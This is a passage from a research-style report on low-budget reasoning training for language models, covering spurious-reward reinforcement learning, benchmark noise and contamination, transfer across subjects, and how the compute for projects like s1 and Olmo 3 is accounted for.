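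Other models did not have the same habits. OLMo, a family of models with public training data, stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards and improved clearly only with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues also trained several model families on a single example, which worked for Qwen but often failed for the others. Much of the early research on small-budget reinforcement learning used Qwen models, so it probably overstated how well these methods work in general.

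The contrast between model families has exceptions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model also gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though it almost never wrote code in its reasoning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that one OLMo checkpoint changed more than another when both were given the same attempts and random rewards. The effect seems to depend on what a given model can already do on a given task.

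Some of the gain may also come from a weak baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore its base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute over spurious rewards, sets out three competing explanations and considers the question open. One is the bias from GRPO's limit, another is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, and the third is that stronger models respond better, since some non-Qwen models gained too.

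Correct rewards still had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was newer than any of the models. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Can longer training go further?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing ability comes from ProRL, an Nvidia project that continued training for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, especially puzzles with letters drawn as two-dimensional patterns. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports its own, cleaner test, in which a model trained in stages on one family of synthetic puzzles ended up solving all of them.

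Both results come from puzzles, which pretraining data probably covers less well than school mathematics. That leaves more for reinforcement learning to add, but it also makes the results a poor guide to mathematics, where most of the small-budget gains have come. More steps don't help indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stalled or began to decline. It proposes sampling more attempts, which uses more computation.

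*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher's guidance may account for much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

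The question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because outsiders rarely know what was in their pretraining data. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one style of solution from the mixture and suppressed the others. The amplified style depended on the size of the model.

Shen and colleagues used chess for the same reason. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles. The continuations came from a model pretrained on the same kind of games, not from a stronger teacher model. A model received a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

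On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models and in some cases fell slightly.

The better a model predicted human games before post-training, the better it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster. When the total budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues found the same link between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

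### Agents and the sharpening tax

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for elicitation because pretraining data contains so much of it. Multi-step tool use is rarer in that data, so post-training might create more of the ability there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 14 open-weight base models with their developers' own post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task.

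The post-trained models did better on the first attempt, but in most settings the base models eventually overtook them. The largest gap highlighted was for Google's Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a benchmark that simulates online shopping.

| Result over 128 attempts (% of tasks) | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| Never succeeded | 12.4 | 44.0 |

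Post-training made the model reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but it more than tripled the share the model never solved. With about three attempts per task, the base model solved more tasks than the post-trained model. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the base model had still not caught up after 128 attempts.

Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple system prompt and accepted their tool commands in a looser format. On one benchmark, this elicitation raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49% without any training. The same changes made the post-trained models perform worse, so the researchers left them out for those models. In the main comparison, they also switched off the post-trained models' long reasoning.

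The "sharpening tax" measures how much less a model benefits from extra attempts after post-training. For each model, Oh and colleagues calculate

S(K) = average over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) ÷ (1 − pass@1)

and subtract the post-trained model's value from the base model's. The result was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons at K = 128. This does not mean that the base model won 36 times. Suppose a base model solves every task one time in five, while its post-trained version always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With three attempts, the base model solves 48.8% and the post-trained model 50%. The tax is still 0.26, because the post-trained model gains nothing from trying again.

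Some of the loss seems avoidable. Oh and colleagues made sampling more random on tasks that were hard for the model and less random on easy ones. In two agent environments, this raised both first-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks the model could solve with repeated attempts.

### Why a small budget favours elicitation

The two sides may be describing models with different starting abilities. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes how often a base model produces a complete solution from whether it can carry out each step when asked for one step at a time. These two properties give three main cases.

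- If the model has the steps and sometimes produces the whole solution, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent.
- If it has the steps but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination, provided that the model succeeds often enough to earn rewards.
- If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first.

Qu tested the second case with three small models on synthetic tasks. Some could do every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also used synthetic tasks and found that post-training improved reasoning only when pretraining had established the basic skills.

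As Qu points out, "sometimes" can refer to very different success rates. A model that succeeds once in five attempts on average will get at least one success in 83% of groups of eight. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will get one in only about one group in 12,500. If that model has 7 billion parameters and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, sampling 100,000 attempts takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is most of the computation used in the whole s1 run, and it produces one expected success on one problem. A project with a budget of this size therefore has to rely on abilities that the base model already shows fairly often, or use a teacher's solutions.

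### What this means for limits on training

If small runs mostly bring out ability the model already had, the base model and the teacher determine how capable the result can be, and the computation that matters most went into training those two models. A limit on large training runs would then restrain small projects too, because they would eventually run out of stronger models to start from. The limit would not affect models that are already public, or any ability in them that nobody has brought out yet.

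If small runs can create new ability, a limit on pretraining protects less, because small projects could keep improving the same base model. Results from puzzles and chess suggest that reinforcement learning can create new ability to some extent. But the ProRL gains took prolonged training, and the chess models gained more when their pretraining was better. For runs as small as s1 or Tina, bringing out existing ability and copying from a teacher model seem to explain the gains better.

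An elicited ability can still be new in practice. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, someone with an automatic checker can sample hundreds of answers and keep the one that passes. Someone without a checker can't tell which answer is right, so the ability is nearly useless to them. A short training run that raises the success rate to 90% makes it useful. An evaluator who asks the base model each question once would probably miss the ability altogether.

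## How well do the gains hold up, and where do they stop?

Most claims for small-budget training rest on AIME scores. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so luck alone can move a score by ten points, and some published gains are not much larger than that.

### What 30 problems can show

If a model solves a typical problem with probability p, its score on n problems has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

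A score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 32% to 68%. Larger tests are less noisy. At the same score, the standard error is 3.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 2.2 points on MATH500.

s1-32B's 12-point AIME lead over o1-preview is weak evidence of a real difference, because the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points.

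Testing two models on the same exam removes some of the noise, because both face the same easy and hard problems. The comparison then depends on how many problems only one of them solves. Muennighoff and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals by resampling the problems 10,000 times and comparing both models on each sample. Their interval for the effect of training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 runs from four fewer AIME problems solved to six more. An interval that wide would be expected if the models disagreed on about seven problems, with the model trained on more data solving four of them and the other solving three. If that pattern held, confirming the advantage would take about 840 problems, or 28 years of AIME exams.

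There is much stronger evidence for the gain from fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples than for the gain from budget forcing. Fine-tuning added 8.6 points on MATH500, more than four standard errors. On AIME it added seven correct answers, and the team's confidence interval for another gap of the same size excluded zero. Budget forcing added two more, which could easily be chance. Even if it never turned a right answer wrong, two changes would both be improvements one time in four by luck.

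### What happened when others repeated the tests

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. Scores for the same model varied by 5 to 15 points, and varied most on the tests with the fewest questions.

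Averaging repeated runs reduces this run-to-run noise but not the error that comes from testing on so few problems. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula above gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run at that score. The squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total, so the choice of problems accounts for about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run part to 1.5 points and leaves the 6.7 unchanged.

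Other details of the procedure mattered too:

- Running the same model on five computer clusters with different chips changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.
- Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points.
- A 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.
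- Models already tuned to follow instructions did worse without their usual prompt format, while some base models did better without one.

This is why Hariri and colleagues argue for treating the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for choosing a final answer as part of the system being tested.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on one type of rented machine, with settings tuned for each model and ten runs per AIME exam. The table shows some of the results, with each model's starting point measured the same way. Alibaba released the underlying Qwen2.5 models before AIME 2025 took place.

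| Model and training | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B (1,000 traces) | 12.3 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 21.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B (114,000 traces) | 12.3 | 30.5 | 7.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Open-RS3 (reinforcement learning) | 28.7 | 29.7 | 22.3 | 24.7 |
| LIMR (reinforcement learning) | 20.7 | 30.7 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

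The s1 recipe held up well in the retest. Training on a thousand traces nearly tripled the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the newer exam, though only to 21%, or about six problems. DeepScaleR, which cost about $4,500, kept a gain of 8 points on both exams. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for three models trained from the same starting point as Tina, but they showed no significant improvement in the retest. LIMR, which applies LIMO's idea to reinforcement learning, gained 10 points on the 2024 exam but none on the 2025 exam.

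Scores may have fallen between the two exams because the 2025 exam was harder, though Hochlehnert and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of overfitting. DeepScaleR's score fell by 6.7 points and its starting model's by 6.4, so the fall is not evidence that DeepScaleR overfit. LIMR's score fell by 22.9 points and its starting model's by only 12.0, which suggests that much of LIMR's gain was specific to older problems.

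The conclusion that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning rests on an uneven comparison. The SFT models learned to imitate a much stronger teacher model, while several of the reinforcement learning runs started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled, which left less to gain.

A separate comparison in the retest helps test whether small training runs add ability or only elicit what a model already has. After training on a thousand traces, s1.1-7B gained 13.5 points at pass@10 on AIME 2024 and 10.4 on AIME 2025, so the training did more than raise single-attempt accuracy to what the model could already reach in several attempts. DeepScaleR gained 9.0 points at pass@1 on AIME 2024 but only 0.2 at pass@10, which is consistent with elicitation. Ten attempts are too few to establish whether either model gained new ability.

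In their retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 51.7% on MATH500 and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version at 74.7%. Training on a single problem brought the base model to 73.6%, so it improved the score on this test about as much as ordinary instruction tuning did.

### Had the models already seen the tests?

The s1 team removed test questions from its own training examples, but it had no control over Alibaba's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for leaked test questions by giving models the first 60% of each problem and seeing whether they completed the rest word for word, which a model that had never seen the problem should rarely do.

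| Problems completed exactly (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama completed the same words as a different question.

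This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained MATH500 and some of AIME 2024. The gains on those tests could still be real, because leaked problems raise a model's score before post-training as well as after. They inflate the gain only if post-training makes the model better at recalling memorised solutions. Wu and colleagues argue that this happens when Qwen models improve with random rewards.

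To test the idea, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with up to 20 steps each, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The answers often had many decimal places, so the model almost never got one exactly right. The team therefore gave partial credit for being close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

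The experiment shows that a small reinforcement learning run with correct rewards can improve performance on unseen problems. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the random-reward results, because long arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition mathematics as well as a new one, and habits that help with one may not help with the other.

Other small-budget models have done well on newer problems. LIMO's first version scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, and VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, a few weeks before they published the model. It passed all the hidden tests in 123 of 128 attempts, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. These are the developer's own measurements, and the 128 attempts cover only 32 problems. In one contest,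 VibeThinker-3B and seven other models each passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts, probably because they all failed the same problem every time. Differences of one or two attempts mean little on a test like this, but memorisation can't easily explain the high overall score.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems and nothing else. They used SFT on correct traces from a larger Qwen model for one version and reinforcement learning for the other.

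| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues found that SFT and reinforcement learning improved mathematics about equally, and that both gains carried over to science. But SFT made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved programming and did no harm elsewhere. SFT also changed the probabilities of the model's output tokens far more than reinforcement learning did, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics. This makes sense, because SFT trains a model to write like its teacher,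 whereas reinforcement learning reinforces text the model produced itself.

The most extreme scores probably reflect how the models format their answers. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has most likely stopped giving a plain yes or no. The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench is also below chance, so much of the apparent gain in planning may come from learning the expected answer format. ACPBench also tests only whether a model can answer questions about plans, not whether it can carry them out, so its scores are little evidence of how well the model would perform as an agent.

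Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 published models using a "transferability index" and found a similar contrast between the two methods. The index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. A low starting score can distort it badly, so the individual test scores are a better guide. One of their own SFT models got an index of +741% on other reasoning tasks, even though its scores fell on two of the four tests, because its ACPBench score had risen from 10.7 to 69.3.

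These results are compatible with Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that SFT generalised better, because the two studies tested different kinds of generalisation, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues used only mathematics tests and asked whether a gain carries over to new problems of the same kind, while Huan and colleagues asked whether it carries over to other kinds of task.

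Further narrow training can also undo a reasoning model's gains. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions with short explanations but no reasoning traces. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B, stopped writing traces on chemistry questions altogether, but their accuracy kept rising, to between 50 and 57%, so checking the answers alone would not have revealed the change.

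The damage showed on other material, such as the school-level word problems in GSM8K. Qwen3-8B still wrote a proper reasoning trace on 60% of them and was right in 98% of those cases. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have been right only about half the time when it skipped the trace. The model could still reason but did so less often. Leaving the empty trace out of the training signal prevented much of the loss in most of the models, with almost no downside. The loss remained difficult to prevent in Ai2's Olmo-3-7B, and training that model on traces from a teacher made it worse.

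### Where VibeThinker-3B falls behind

VibeThinker-3B went through a final stage of training on instructions and scores 93.4% on IFEval, so a small model can avoid that kind of damage. Its clearest weakness is knowledge. Xu and colleagues compared it with larger models in June 2026:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Best in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 95.8 (GLM-5) |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4 | 83.8 (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
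| OJBench (hard programming problems) | 38.6 | 58.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 91.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that depends heavily on specialist knowledge. That is about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields (69.7%), but 21.7 points below Gemini 3 Pro. The gap is 43 of the 198 questions, far too many to be explained by chance. Developers have released stronger models since June. Having VibeThinker-3B check its own claims across 32 solutions raised its score only to 72.9%.

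Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can hold a compact set of reasoning methods, while broad knowledge takes many parameters. The GPQA result fits this view, but size doesn't fully explain the gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, with only a third more parameters, scored 76.2% in the same comparison, so some of the gap probably comes from VibeThinker's specialised training or its older base model.

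VibeThinker-3B also trails by 20 points on OJBench, which tests programming rather than knowledge, so missing knowledge isn't its only problem.

### Long tasks and the cost of the frontier

All of these tests consist of short, self-contained problems. The s1, LIMO, Tina and VibeThinker-3B papers report no results on jobs that take a person many hours, such as building and debugging a large program, and the models' scores on short problems are a poor guide to how they would do on such jobs. In the LeetCode contests, VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111, but few people would choose the 3-billion-parameter model for a long software project.

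Small error rates matter more on long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A short test would barely distinguish the two models. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but short tests hardly measure this skill.

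Reinforcement learning on such tasks takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a million tokens per attempt. At 10 operations per parameter per token, one attempt takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, about as much as the whole 13-parameter TinyLoRA run. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 800 times as much as s1. Fine-tuning on one recorded success per task would take only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but it would require another model that could already do the tasks.

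One reason for a leading developer to keep spending on reinforcement learning is that it has no stronger model to copy. Another is that, according to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, scores in mathematics and programming seemed to rise by a similar amount each time developers multiplied their reinforcement learning computation by a fixed factor. With this pattern, the first few tenfold increases require very little computation, so small projects can make them. Each later increase requires ten times as much as the one before.

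The reinforcement learning runs Epoch AI examined varied widely in compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, after fine-tuning on traces from an OpenAI model, while Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much as o1, which came out four months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise spending on this kind of training to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

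Epoch AI also expected limits, since suitable problems might run short and it was unclear how well the training would carry over to work that is hard to check automatically. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's traces can replace much of the reinforcement learning, so readers can't infer from a high score how much a developer spent.

### Catching up is different from passing

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. These companies can invent better methods, copy published or leaked ones, or train on the leaders' outputs. Copying methods and training on outputs mainly help a company catch up. To overtake the leaders, it has to invent better methods, but the leaders have more computing power for experiments and, in Epoch AI's view, probably the best researchers.

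Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computation a company needs for broad ability several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The savings can be far larger for one narrow skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen2.5 models, it saved several-fold in pretraining computation as measured by the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, but orders of magnitude as measured by MATH. VibeThinker-3B is similarly much stronger in mathematics than in science. Epoch AI also notes that the leaders could keep their best models private, and that reasoning well across many kinds of task probably still requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

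The small-budget projects have produced models that catch up with stronger ones, but none has shown an important ability that the best models of the time lacked. s1-32B came within one AIME problem of the Gemini model it was trained to imitate, and VibeThinker-3B reached scores that much larger models had already reached. VibeThinker-3B comes closest to being an exception with its 97.1% on AIME 2026, the highest score in the comparison, which it reached using its claim-checking method. But its lead over GLM-5 is less than half a problem, and its score came from combining 32 solutions, while the other models were scored without such help.

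That is a limit on what small budgets have achieved so far. Reinforcement learning could in principle take a model past its teacher, because the reward depends on a checker rather than the teacher's answers. DeepSeek's V3-Base slightly outscored the model that wrote its training traces. Such gains have been small and confined to subjects where a program can mark the answer.

### How high is the starting point now?

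The frontier still matters to small projects because open-weight models follow it. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1, with similar scores, four months later. In April 2026, Epoch AI described open models as trailing closed ones by a roughly constant lag on its capabilities index, which means the best model anyone can download improves about as fast as the frontier.

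GPQA Diamond gives an idea of how far the starting point has risen since s1.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where s1 started | 32 billion | 49.0 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 32 billion | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 76.2 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 12 billion | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 88.4 |

The overall change is large, though small differences aren't meaningful because different teams ran these tests. A 4-billion-parameter model that anyone can download now beats s1-32B by about 17 points with no further training. In the June comparison, the largest Qwen3.5 model is within 4 points of the best closed model. That comparison covers short questions, and the gap on long tasks may well be wider.

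The rise also changes what a small budget can achieve. The s1 team turned a chat model into a reasoning model, but downloadable models have now usually had that training already. A new project would gain less from a thousand traces of competition mathematics and might do better to train on a subject that the model's developer neglected.

The lag could grow. Epoch AI notes that it depends on which companies publish their weights, and that Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Most of the small-budget work started from Alibaba's Qwen models.

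## What does the whole project cost, and which parts could an outsider see?

The s1 team downloaded its Qwen base model for free, although Alibaba had probably used millions of dollars' worth of computing to train it. The team's final training run took 7 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) values an H100-hour at $2, so the run would cost about $14. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

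Between the download and the final run, the team sent well over 100,000 requests to other companies' models and trained several versions of its own for comparison. That work cost far more than the final run, and other companies could see some of it.

### An s1-sized project, part by part

Dollar figures for chip time assume $2 per H100-hour. Several of the sizes are estimates.

| Part | Size | Who paid | Must a second developer repeat it? | Who could observe it |
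|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about $7 million | Alibaba | No, the weights are public | Chip suppliers, power companies, Alibaba's staff |
| Teacher traces | 59,029 requests | The s1 team or Google | Only for a new subject | Google |
| Filtering | 103,000 attempts by Qwen models, about 128,000 requests to Claude | The s1 team | Only for a new subject | Anthropic, the chips' owner |
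| Other training runs | At least 436 GPU-hours, $870 | Stanford, at least in part | Mostly not | The chips' owner |
| Final run | 7 GPU-hours, $14 | Stanford, at least in part | Yes, for a new model | The chips' owner |
| Evaluation | About half a GPU-hour per round, $1 | Stanford, at least in part | Yes | The chips' owner |
| Use | About 13 GPU-hours per 10,000 long answers, $25 | Whoever runs the model | Yes | The chips' owner, the users |

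Alibaba says it pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that comes in the same size, is useful for estimating the chip time. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that its pretraining took 1.05 million GPU-hours for about 5.5 trillion tokens. At the same rate, 18 trillion tokens would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, or about $7 million.

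Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1K contains 4.7 million tokens and that they went through it five times, so the final run took 6 × 32 billion parameters × 23.5 million tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is about half the estimate based on chip time, because the chips ran at about 18% of peak rather than the assumed 40%. Pretraining the base model took roughly 770,000 times as much compute.

The traces from Gemini averaged 3,600 tokens, so the full set of 59,029 came to about 210 million tokens. Gemini's size is not public, but a model like R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate that many tokens, more than three times the compute used in the final run.

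The chip time depends on how efficiently the model generates text. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that reinforcement learning, which is mostly generation, achieves 5 to 20% of peak speed (1 to 10% in their appendix). At 10%, generating the traces would take about 44 H100-hours.

For the difficulty filter, two Qwen models attempted up to 51,581 questions each. If they wrote 1,000 tokens per attempt, this took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly as much as the final run. Claude marked the attempts and sorted 24,496 questions. If each attempt and each sorted question took one request, the team sent Anthropic about 128,000 requests, more than twice as many as it sent Google. If each request used 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost between $1 and $10, the bill was $260 to $2,600, at least 18 times the value of the final run.

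The team's largest run, training on all 59,000 examples, was made only for comparison and took 394 GPU-hours, or about $790. The team also trained on three other sets of a thousand examples, tried a shorter maximum text length, and trained on new traces from R1 and from Claude 3.7. These six runs took about 7 GPU-hours each, which adds about 42. The paper may leave out other runs.

The three tests have 728 questions in total. At the answer lengths that Muennighoff and colleagues report, s1-32B generates about 2.5 million tokens to answer them all once, which takes about half an H100-hour at 10% of the GPU's peak throughput. The team evaluated many models and settings, so its total evaluation compute was much higher.

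If the model becomes popular, using it soon takes more computation than training it did. A 7,000-token answer takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so ten thousand such answers take as much computation as the final training run. A service producing a million a day would need about 50 H100s running continuously.

Excluding evaluation and use, the team did or commissioned about 500 GPU-hours of work, not counting Claude's GPU-hours. The final run accounts for between 1 and 2% of that. The total cost, about $1,000 plus Anthropic's fees, is still small for a research project. The paper has ten authors, and their time was almost certainly worth more than the computing.

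### What should an official count include?

s1 took about 7 GPU-hours or close to 500, depending on what is counted. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out failed experiments and reusable text from another model, which gives the lower figure. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count everything a developer spends on a model, including discarded training runs and requests to outside models. This would give the higher figure, although they accept that it is not always clear whether a piece of research belongs to a particular model.

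They prefer the broader count because a narrow one encourages developers to move work into whatever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported development costs below $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, from which part of V3's ability was distilled.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets for free from someone else, because their costs are often impossible to trace and everyone else can use them too. They suggest an exception for anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count. The exemption applies in full to s1, so both approaches leave out Alibaba's pretraining, by far the largest item.

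Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for money and for computation. This could help with cases like the Claude requests in s1, because an outsider can't tell how much computation they took but could see what they cost from an invoice.

### What other headline figures leave out

Filtering probably exceeded training compute by a wider margin in LIMO than in s1, because Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems. Their first filter used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For 20 million problems, one 500-token attempt per problem would take about 430 H100-hours at 10% of peak throughput, and three 1,000-token attempts per problem would take about 2,600. Ye and colleagues do not report how many problems were left for R1 and the other reasoning models, so the compute used by the second filter is hard to estimate. The final training run, on 817 examples, was probably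 about as small as s1's.

Research that compares training methods can also take far more computation than any single run. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), a typical run took 2 to 6 hours on one chip, but the original set of experiments took about 2,500 H100-hours. That total includes configurations the paper does not report and the search for good settings.

Ai2 has published unusually complete figures for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s. The figure includes time lost to crashes, evaluation and the final search for settings, but not most of the research behind the recipe, which the team developed on smaller models.

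The search for settings was large compared with s1. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000. The team then merged the models from two runs and continued from the result, so about half of the chip time went into models it dropped.

Morrison and colleagues count 97,000 GPU-hours, worth about $193,000, for the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Nearly all of those hours went to reinforcement learning. The total excludes the fine-tuning that the reasoning and chat versions share. The chat version's own post-training took 7,100 GPU-hours and a seventeenth as much energy.

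Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU-hours, or $16.7 million, for the whole Olmo 3 family. Development, which includes failed runs, tests of different data and searches for settings, took 82.2% of those hours. Its share was 68.5% in pretraining but more than 91% in every kind of post-training. Generating training data took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips, which the team counts separately because the hours are not directly comparable.

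Commercial developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate how much of each company's spending on research computing went into final training runs for released models:

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

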